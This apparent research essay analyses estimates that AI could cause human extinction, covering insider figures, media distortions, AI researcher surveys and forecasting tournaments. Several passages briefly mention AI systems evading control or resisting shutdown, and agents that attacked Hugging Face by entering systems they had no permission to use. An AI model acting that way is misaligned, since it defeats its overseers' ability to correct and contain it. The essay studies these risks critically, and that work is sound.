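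| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | Not stated | Not stated | September 2026, video for Palisade Research, in The Jerusalem Post |
| Dario Amodei | 25%; also 10–25% | Things go "really, really badly"; a catastrophic outcome | Not stated | Not stated | Date not given, in Basir and Scribner |
| Paul Christiano | About 20% | AI misalignment ends normal life, by death or otherwise | One year | Not stated | November 2026, Hinton Lectures, in Wilkins |
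| Noah Smith | About 10% | Extinction or collapse of civilisation through misuse of AI | Not stated | Not stated | Early 2026, podcast with Shapira |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "p(doom)", not defined | Not stated | Not stated | Date not given, in Scribner |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "p(doom)", not defined | Not stated | Not stated | Date not given, video on YouTube, in Scribner |
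| Yann LeCun | No number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "p(doom)", not defined | Not stated | Not stated | Date not given, post on X, in Scribner |
| Yoshua Bengio, chair of the *International AI Safety Report* | No number; compares the current path to Russian roulette | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Date not given, in IBTimes Australia |

### Converting between periods

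Comparing estimates for different periods requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. The simplest is that the risk is the same every year. Under that assumption, if the probability over t years is p, the probability over T years is 1 − (1 − p)^(T/t).

If the risk of extinction stays constant, 10% per decade is about 1.05% a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10)) and about 54% over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 (1 − 0.9^7.4). Adding 10% for each decade would give 74%, which is too high because humanity can only die out once. On the same assumption, a person who gives 10% for the next decade is far more pessimistic than one who gives 10% for the rest of the century.

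Basir reports that Hinton puts the probability of extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, which at a constant rate would be 3.5% to 7.2% per decade. But Hinton told Newsnight that 10% for a single decade was not unreasonable. He may have become more worried, or he may think most of the danger falls in the first ten years. He may also never have meant the numbers to be compared so closely, since he told CNN in August that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

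A constant rate is a sensible assumption for asteroid impacts, because surviving this century doesn't make an impact in the next one less likely. It is a poor assumption for AI if most of the danger comes when people first build superintelligence. If people survive because they have built it safely, the yearly risk might fall close to zero, but if they survive because nobody has built it yet, they still face that danger.

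Suppose one forecaster thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 90% chance by 2100, and a 20% chance of killing everyone soon after it arrives. Multiplying these gives a 10% risk of extinction by 2036 and 18% by 2100. Another forecaster also gives a 90% chance of arrival by 2100, but only 12.5% by 2036, and thinks superintelligence would have an 80% chance of killing everyone soon after it arrives. His estimate of the extinction risk is also 10% by 2036, but 72% by 2100.

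Both forecasters could truthfully say "10% within a decade", but the first would expect humanity to survive the arrival of superintelligence and the second would expect extinction. The constant-rate figure of 54% would be much too high for the first forecaster and much too low for the second. To extend Hubinger's estimate to 2100, we would need to know when he expects superintelligence to arrive and how dangerous he thinks it would be then.

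### How coverage altered Hubinger's figure

Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could kill all humans* (Abraham and Kalia, 2026) accurately reported the estimate's minimum probability and time period. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* also made clear that the estimate was Hubinger's personal view. Other reports attributed the estimate to someone else or changed its deadline or conditions.

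The Canadian newspaper L'Express attributed the figure to Coxon, reporting that Coxon was convinced AI had a 10% chance of killing all humans within ten years. Coxon gave no such number. The error matters because Hubinger still works at Anthropic and leads the relevant research there, while Coxon had worked on pretraining and had left.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but then describes his claim as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030". She may have combined his number with Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade". At a constant rate, his 10% over ten years is about 4% over four years, so the change of deadline more than doubles the estimate.

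In *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, published by the San Francisco news site SFist, Maxwell (2026) dropped "greater than" from Hubinger's estimate and wrote that the danger applied "without proper safeguards". Hubinger stated no such condition, and Maxwell's wording allows readers to assume that good safeguards would remove the risk Hubinger described.

Even careful reports often refer to a 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone. Taken literally, this is the probability that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which is higher than the probability that it does. Hubinger contributed to the confusion by writing that AI "could kill all humans" and then that "it" was above 10%. He almost certainly meant the probability that AI will kill everyone.

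Lists of estimates have also caused confusion. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and then includes Amodei's 10–25% in a table of p(doom) values, although Amodei was not estimating extinction. IBTimes Australia calls the figures from Hinton, Hubinger, Amodei and Yudkowsky "different numbers on the same claim", namely that the default path is unsafe. None of the figures is an estimate of that claim, though all four people might well agree with it.

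### What an insider's estimate is worth

People at frontier developers can see unreleased models, internal measurements of AI research and incidents that the public hears about months later, if at all. This gives them better evidence about how fast AI is improving and how often models evade control. Their access helps them much less in judging the later steps of the argument, such as whether a virus could reach every isolated community.

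Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* agrees with Marcus that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields their extinction scenarios involve. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) similarly argues that Hubinger's job title, alignment science lead, will make most people assume his "10%" is an expert estimate, even though no established field has a record of predicting extinction by AI.

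Gold is right about Hubinger's 10% estimate, but Hubinger is well placed to judge one important part of it, which is whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence. He says it does not. That statement is better evidence than the estimate because it concerns something he can observe at work.

Nobody will be able to grade the number properly either. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested forecasters by making them state a measurable event and a deadline, and then waiting. If humanity is still alive in 2036, Hubinger's 10% could still have been reasonable, and if humanity has gone extinct, nobody will be left to assess his estimate.

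Hubinger, Williams, Nanda, Irving and Turner have all worked on AI safety, and people often choose that work because they are already worried. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 AI researchers put the risk of extinction above 10%. If half of them go into safety, but only 5% of the other 800 do, the field will have 100 worried researchers and 40 less worried ones. About 71% of safety researchers would then put the risk above 10%, compared with 20% of all AI researchers, even if nobody had learned anything about the risk from working in the field.

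The same problem affects Samuel Marks's remark that senior employees are more concerned. Senior employees might see more alarming evidence, but Anthropic's founders were already worried about AI when they started the company, and its earliest recruits, many of whom are presumably senior by now, probably joined for the same reason. Selection can also lower insiders' estimates, because people who think building superintelligence means near-certain death are unlikely to take a job building it.

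A change in one person's view is more informative, because their original outlook cannot explain it. Lichtenberg recounts that when Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he had previously thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner. This makes his concern harder to attribute to lifelong pessimism, although it is better evidence about when AI will arrive than about whether it will kill anyone.

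Smith also changed his mind, and was unusually frank about how he reached his new number. He asked several leading chatbots for their estimates, which began at about 1.5%. He then "badgered" them with further considerations until they reached about 10%. After looking at a 2023 study in which forecasters' answers clustered near zero and near 10%, he decided that people had "better act as if the ten percenters are right".

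This is weak support for 10%. The chatbots' final answer partly reflects how hard Smith pushed them, and his last step is a reason for caution that someone who put the risk at 3% could also accept. His reason for worrying more is stronger than his way of choosing a number. Three years earlier, he had thought language models could only talk to people, and he had not foreseen that they would write and run code by themselves.

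Smith's method also shows how estimates spread, since he took account of other people's numbers and others can now use his in the same way. Hinton's answer to Newsnight came within days of Hubinger's post and covered the same event and period, so the two are hard to treat as independent. Talking Points Memo makes fun of a community whose members introduce themselves as an "under 10% guy" or an "over 10% guy".

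Lichtenberg compares the reaction to Coxon with an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so repetition doesn't discredit the 10% figure. But ten people who heard it from one another may provide little more evidence than one person.

### The charge of fear marketing

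Shendruk considers it "a safe bet" that someone benefits when AI insiders warn of extinction. She argues that the warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as fraud using faked videos of politicians, and from the question of who profits. Harford thinks they also draw attention away from nuclear war and pandemics. Both effects could be real even if every warning is sincere. Fear marketing is a further charge, that insiders exaggerate the danger for gain.

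Coxon's resignation is hard to explain this way, because he gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving when he did. Axios contrasts him with researchers who resigned from other companies after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested.

His remaining equity in OpenAI might gain value if frightening stories made all AI companies look more important, but the slowdown he wants would probably reduce its value, so money is a poor explanation for what he did. His sacrifice is evidence only of his own sincerity and doesn't establish the motives of Hubinger or Amodei, who are still at Anthropic.

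The warnings have also been bad for business in some ways. Gary Marcus called for a boycott of OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer products, Newport reports, and Senator Bernie Sanders has been working on legislation to pause AI development. President Trump did not grant the industry's request for regulation and called it a "hoax". Marketing campaigns can go wrong, but a company that wanted only to impress investors could boast about its models without suggesting that they might kill people.

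The extinction warning is also older than the AI companies. Klainerman traces it to a 1983 essay by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who drew on I. J. Good's 1965 argument about machines that design better machines. Neither man was selling an AI product. In the passages Klainerman quotes, Vinge predicts a world "far beyond our understanding", which is not quite extinction. According to L'Express, a Boston programmer seems to have first used the term p(doom) in 2009, six years before OpenAI existed, and Yudkowsky later popularised it.

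This history refutes the idea that AI companies invented the fear to sell products, but they could still be exploiting it. That is harder to believe because the warnings come from people who have left the companies as well as from executives and publicists. Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind in July 2026 and warned two months later that time might be running out.

Newport is as angry with the developers as any of their critics, but he doubts that profit explains their behaviour. He thinks the dangerous systems are agents that run unsupervised for days with access to hacking tools, and that companies could stop developing them with "essentially zero impact" on expected revenue. He guesses that they continue because of a quasi-religious belief that superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it. Anthropic would reject his claim about revenue, since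 it says in its prospectus that without self-improving AI it will lose to rivals.

If Newport is right about the ideology, the people giving these estimates mean what they say, but they may have reached their beliefs through faith more than evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, object that the estimates don't come from a validated method. They do not accuse forecasters of intending to mislead, and their objection would hold even if every forecaster were honest.

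## What surveys of AI researchers found

Hubinger, Turner and the other insiders whose estimates made headlines chose to speak publicly, and most of them work on AI safety. A survey can put the same question to thousands of researchers who never volunteered an opinion. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the largest survey of this kind in October 2023, and it is still the usual baseline for researchers' views on human extinction.

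For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues, including NeurIPS and ICML, and found 18,459 working email addresses. In the invitation, they said only that the survey concerned the future of AI progress, and they offered $50 or an equivalent reward for about 16 minutes' work. 2,778 people (15%) responded.

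Every respondent received a general question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that it will eventually exist and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

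| Outcome that researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming it exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
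| Future AI advances cause extinction or such disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The last column is the source of the often-quoted finding that 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The range covers the results of four different questions and is not a margin of error.

On the question about control, the 51% gave a chance of at least 10%. The peer-reviewed version, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published under the same title in 2025, refers at one point to researchers who gave "a greater than 10% chance". That cannot be right for this question, because the median answer was 10%, so no more than half of the respondents can have answered above 10%. Some of the 51% must therefore have answered exactly 10%, and they would not have agreed with Hubinger's "more than 10%" even if he had been estimating the same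 event.

### How a median of 5% and a mean of 16% can both be right

Suppose eleven researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The median is the sixth answer, 5%. The answers add up to 174, so the mean is 174 divided by eleven, or 15.8%. The two highest answers make up 120 of those 174 points. If the highest answer were 20% instead of 80%, the mean would fall to 10.4% and the median would still be 5%.

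The median is the answer given by the researcher in the middle. The mean is the probability you get by giving every researcher's answer equal weight. A government deciding how many precautions to take might prefer the mean, because the median would be the same whether the most worried researchers had answered 20% or 100%. But a few careless answers of 80% or 100% can raise the mean a good deal, and nobody can tell from the data which answers were careless.

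Five of the eleven researchers (45%) gave a probability of at least 10%, but only three (27%) gave more than 10%.

The AI researchers surveyed disagreed widely about the chance that AI could wipe out humanity. On the broad question about future AI advances, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, and a quarter of respondents gave answers above that range. The headlines in January 2024 made the median answer sound like a shared belief. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they were all variations on researchers thinking there was a 5% chance of that outcome.

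### Small changes of wording

AI advances could cause extinction without anyone losing control of AI, for example if a terrorist misused an obedient system. The question about losing control should therefore have drawn answers no higher than the broad question, but its mean was 3.2 points higher. AI Impacts randomly assigned different people to the two questions, and with groups this large, chance alone would produce such a gap in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The cause is presumably the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific route to disaster more likely than disaster in general because it is easier to imagine.

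The general question produced a discrepancy in the other direction. Its mean was 9%, little more than half the mean for the broad extinction question, even though it covered any "extremely bad" outcome and had respondents assume that the machines would exist, both of which should raise the answers. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which probably discouraged them from putting a large number on the worst one.

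The medians look steadier than the means, partly because respondents rounded their answers. On the broad question, at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less and 47% answered 10% or more, so at most 3% answered anything in between. Many may have used "5%" to mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

Because respondents round their answers, a small difference in opinion can also change the median a lot. On the question about control, the share answering 10% or more was 51% instead of 47%, which doubled the median. If researchers' median estimate doubles in a future survey, it might therefore be because about four in a hundred changed their minds.

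Wording can have much larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when the question included the odds of other rare events for comparison. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' quantitative training may protect them from the largest effects, but accept that a similar effect could exist in their own survey.

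### What the questions leave out

None of the three direct questions separates extinction from disempowerment. A researcher who thought there was a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance that people would survive without power would answer 10%, as would one who thought the chances were 9% and 1%. Each answer is therefore an upper limit on that person's estimate of the chance of extinction. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents who predicted "extremely bad" outcomes mostly had extinction or permanent disempowerment in mind, because the medians for the general and direct questions were similar. But the medians don't show how respondents divided the probability between the two.

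The questions also are not limited to the next ten years. One covers a century, and the others have no deadline. Taken together, the respondents gave only a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible by 2047, so many of them would have expected most of the danger to come after 2036.

The median researcher in 2023 was much less worried than Hubinger is now, giving a lower probability to a broader outcome over a much longer period. Hubinger may have better or newer evidence, but the survey doesn't support his estimate. It also doesn't support treating extinction as a fringe concern, since most respondents gave an outcome this severe at least a 5% chance.

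The survey also measured what researchers expected to happen, including any government response. A reader commenting on Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that some optimistic forecasters may be assuming that governments will ban or seriously restrict the technology. If so, their low estimates are not a reason to leave it unrestricted.

### The 85% who did not reply

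A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a large survey of experts, but the results could still be substantially biased. If researchers who would answer 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as others, the 47% on the broad question would represent only about 31% of everyone AI Impacts contacted. If they were half as likely to reply, the true figure would be about 64%. It would be 10% only if they were eight times as likely to reply, which is hard to believe because the invitation did not mention danger.

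Grace and colleagues checked for bias by comparing public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The shortage of industry researchers probably made little difference to the extinction results, because the median answer was 5% in both industry and academia. The survey also doesn't seem to have attracted mainly enthusiasts, since only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

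This is more checking than most surveys get. Katja Grace, who leads the project, complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. But the comparison was between people's careers, and professors with the same number of citations can differ in how much they fear AI. The comparison therefore makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

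Publicity doesn't seem to have had much effect on the answers. When AI Impacts asked the broad question in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the median was also 5% and the mean was 15.7%. On the general question, the mean fell from 14% to 9% over a period in which researchers brought forward their forecast for high-level machine intelligence by 13 years.

### When the audience selects itself

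Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and 170 of 549 people replied. They gave a mean probability of 18% that human-level AI would prove "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The mean was 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, but 8% among the field's most cited authors.

An event at Harvard in March 2026 drew a much more self-selected group. Nate Soares gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the anonymous answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Kestin and Soares adapted the question from AI Impacts' broad one about extinction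 or disempowerment. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was about 50%, compared with 5% and 16.2% among AI researchers.

Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, but there are other explanations. People answering the Harvard question were told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which excludes futures in which governments step in. They also chose from seven ranges instead of filling in a blank. Only two of the ranges were below 20%, which may have suggested that higher answers were normal. AI had also improved a great deal since 2023.

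Kestin and Soares also asked a question in the same words other pollsters had used, which makes the results easier to compare. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The dates and groups differ, but the people who chose to attend the talk were plainly more worried than most.

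After the event, the median answer on extinction or disempowerment moved up to the 60–80% range and the mean rose to about 57%. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their answers and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Good arguments may have persuaded some of the audience, and others may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Either way, about an hour of discussion changed many of the newcomers' answers, so their original numbers cannot have been very firm.

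### Newer surveys

The 2023 answers are now three years old. AI Impacts repeated the survey with 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The newer extinction results matter more, but AI Impacts' own figures for them could not be found.

The closest available source is a second-hand chart, which the commentator Richard Hanania reproduces from a survey dated December 2024. He doesn't name AI Impacts or give the exact question. As Hanania reads the chart, a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

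Even if this is the AI Impacts survey, the apparent doubling of the median since 2023 isn't enough to conclude, without the question's wording, that researchers have become more worried. The 2023 question about control already had a median of 10%, and the median tends to jump between 5% and 10% when only a few people change their minds. The middle half of the newer answers covers 24 points, compared with 19 for the broad question in 2023 and 29 for the question about control. The figures do suggest that researchers had not become much less worried by the end of 2024.

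Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, only 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress. The questions differed, so support for a slowdown may have risen less than these figures suggest. Researchers can also want a slowdown because they worry about unemployment, cyberattacks or concentrated power, even if they think extinction is very unlikely.

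*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares 241 language models' answers to AI Impacts' broad question with the 1,321 human answers from 2023. The models' figure adds little to the human ones. Language models learn from text written by people, including a lot about AI, so they may be repeating estimates that people have published.

### Why a million deaths is the wrong threshold

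*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another recent study, from MIT FutureTech's AI Risk Initiative, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. Readers can easily mistake this larger-sounding result for an estimate of extinction.

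But "catastrophic" could mean, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. In the main forecasting studies, a global catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity, which is over 800 times as many people. The financial threshold doesn't require any deaths, and Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. An expert could consistently think that a cyberattack on that scale is quite likely by 2030 and that the chance of human extinction is one in a million.

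NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* nevertheless presented the result as a less alarming view than Hinton's 10% estimate of extinction. It also reported that the experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI, although they had given more than 10% to each of 18 risks. If those risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18). The risks overlap, so the combined figure would be lower, but a single figure of 10% understates what the experts said. NDTV's comparison therefore makes the study look more relevant to extinction than it is, and the experts less worried about ordinary disasters than they are.

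The study has more bearing on whether developers are being reckless. When the experts assumed that developers and governments would adopt pragmatic mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%:

- dangerous capabilities;
- weapons and cyberattacks;
- environmental harm;
- inequality and unemployment;
- centralisation of power.

If practical measures can bring the other 13 down, leaving those measures out is harder to justify. But the count doesn't show how much the measures would help, because a risk that fell from 11% to 9% would drop off the list just like one that fell from 40% to 1%.

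### Experts in building AI

AI researchers know how their systems work and how fast they have improved, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting in general. One of the survey's own results is also a reason for caution. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When it asked other respondents the same about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and Grace and her colleagues can't fully explain the gap of almost 70 years.

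The average of many poor guesses can be good if people err in different directions, as when some people in a crowd guess an ox's weight too high and others too low. But AI researchers read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so they may all be wrong in the same direction about something none of them has seen. Surveying more of them would measure their opinion more precisely without correcting a shared mistake.

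In 2023, 55% of the researchers asked said that concern about future risks from AI was due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% to human extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought about them little. Worry may have led some researchers to think about the subject, just as it may lead people to work on AI safety. The survey can't show which came first because it questioned each researcher only once.

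## What forecasting tournaments and panels found

The AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey took about 16 minutes, and nobody asked them to defend their numbers or rewarded them for being right. Forecasting researchers ask about the same dangers under stricter rules. They define each event precisely enough that people could later agree whether it happened, and they set a deadline. Forecasters write down their reasons, read other people's and revise their own numbers, and they can earn money for forecasting well.

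It is hard to pay forecasters for accurate predictions about human extinction, because the deadline is decades away and nobody would be alive to collect a prize for predicting it correctly. To address this, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, used a method called reciprocal scoring in its 2022 tournament. On questions with deadlines after 2030, forecasters gave their own probabilities and also predicted the other participants' answers. The closer these predictions were to the actual answers, the higher the forecasters scored.

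This rewards people for learning what others know and how they reason, but someone could predict everyone else's answers perfectly without knowing whether any of them was right.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or other global dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But her table lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so she probably swapped the two numbers.

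Participants went through four stages, refining their forecasts and written reasoning in teams. The institute also gave prizes for good reasoning. It asked separately about extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) and global catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dead within five years). The table shows the median forecasts for AI causing each outcome.

| By the end of | Extinction: AI experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Global catastrophe: AI experts | Global catastrophe: superforecasters |
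|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 5% | 0.73% |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 12% | 2.13% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause human extinction (0.38% versus 0.074%). Presumably they expected a nuclear war to leave survivors.

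Both groups were far less worried than Hubinger is now. The median AI expert gave extinction a 1.1% chance by 2050, while Hubinger gives it more than 10% by 2036. But the forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so neither group had seen the evidence that has alarmed people since.

The experts' estimates may also be high because of who took part. About 42% of experts across all fields had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. Only about 30 AI experts answered the AI questions, so the choice of whom to invite could have affected their median substantially.

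The smallest numbers are the hardest to interpret. This project also ran the experiment in which a change of wording shifted college graduates' answers almost a millionfold. In a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader asked whether an expert who says 2% might have said "1 in 50,000" if the question had asked for odds. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect among experts, because most had settled views, and among superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. Nobody in the discussion cited a test of either group.

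Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.24% for AI experts and 0.088% for superforecasters. This is weak evidence for the lower numbers, partly because the top fifth of AI experts consisted of five people. Superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting each other, while both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may just know how their friends think.

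The superforecasters still gave AI high priority despite the low probability they assigned to extinction. Before and after the tournament, the institute asked participants how they would divide money and researchers' time among global dangers. Both groups gave AI the largest share in every case but one. After the tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear risk more of an imaginary $50 billion than they gave AI.

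### Why debate changed so few minds

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the designers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce good predictions that both groups could accept. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading others.

Some participants blame the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Feedback often took more than a week, and by then they had forgotten their reasoning. Their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant doubted that anyone could settle such complicated questions in comment threads and had wanted to set up calls. A participant who commented on Astral Codex Ten thought most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine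 learning and hadn't engaged with serious criticism of their views.

Many of the experts also dropped out, 51% by one reader's account, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to their opinions or unusually keen to debate human extinction.

But a better forum might not have helped much. People who forecast high risks from AI also tended to forecast high risks from pathogens and nuclear weapons, and knowing a lot about AI can't explain a high forecast for nuclear war. Some of the disagreement must come from a more general sense of how fragile the world is. The most and least worried participants also agreed surprisingly well on 45 questions about the next few years, but drew very different conclusions about the rest of the century.

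Nor did the groups differ mainly over whether advanced AI would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI able to replace human labour fully, would exist by 2070. Superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high when both groups took AGI for granted. (These medians cover only the people who answered the follow-up, so they differ from those in the table.)

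### Sceptics and worried experts work together

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and much more time. It recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the results.

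They had eight weeks to read, discuss and make forecasts, and this time there were video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. At the start, the median probabilities of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 were 0.10% for the sceptics and 25% for the worried group. At the end they were 0.12% and 20%. Six worried participants had lowered their estimates, but three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

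The 20% and the 0.12% are forecasts of existential catastrophe, which the project defined as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which fewer than a million people remained or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. This differs from the tournament's definitions of both extinction and global catastrophe. Permanent AI rule over billions of prosperous people would not count as an existential catastrophe under the project's definition. One reader of the report, who otherwise shared the worried group's outlook, thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

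The unusual definition doesn't explain the gap between the groups. When the institute asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still far apart, at 32% and 1%. The institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so the worried group's 20% can't be taken as the typical view of AI experts.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either. The participants therefore searched for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100.

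Forecasters may expect even a good crux to change their estimates only slightly. In one of the institute's illustrations, a worried participant starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance that the answer to some question will be yes. A yes would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is, has to equal the present estimate (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%), because a participant who expected the answer to lower their estimate on average should have lowered it already. A sceptic who starts at 1% might go to 3.37% after a yes and 0.41% after a no. That would be a large change for the sceptic but would do little to bring the two together.

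The best crux for both groups was whether ARC Evals, now called METR, would find before 2030 that AI systems could operate autonomously, including by resisting attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

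Even this question was ambiguous. A reader pointed out that an AI system might meet the criteria by paying several cloud providers to run backup copies, or it might have to break into secure computing clusters, which is far harder. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got into systems they had no permission to use, but OpenAI could still stop them, so the attack doesn't clearly resolve the question.

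Another of the more informative questions was whether participants' peers would become more or less worried. The institute thinks people would treat a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of new evidence. The result may also reflect how much people in each camp rely on one another.

Four disagreements remained at the end:

- how long AI will take to far surpass humans in every relevant area;
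- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing everyone would still be hard for a very advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

These views reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and they were more willing to trust an argument with many steps.

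The groups were much closer on the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, to severe harm from AI within the next thousand years. Severe harm included major population decline and very low well-being as well as extinction. This is a much broader set of outcomes, so the longer period alone doesn't explain why the estimates were closer. But many sceptics clearly didn't regard AI as safe, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

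### The panel's forecasts in 2026

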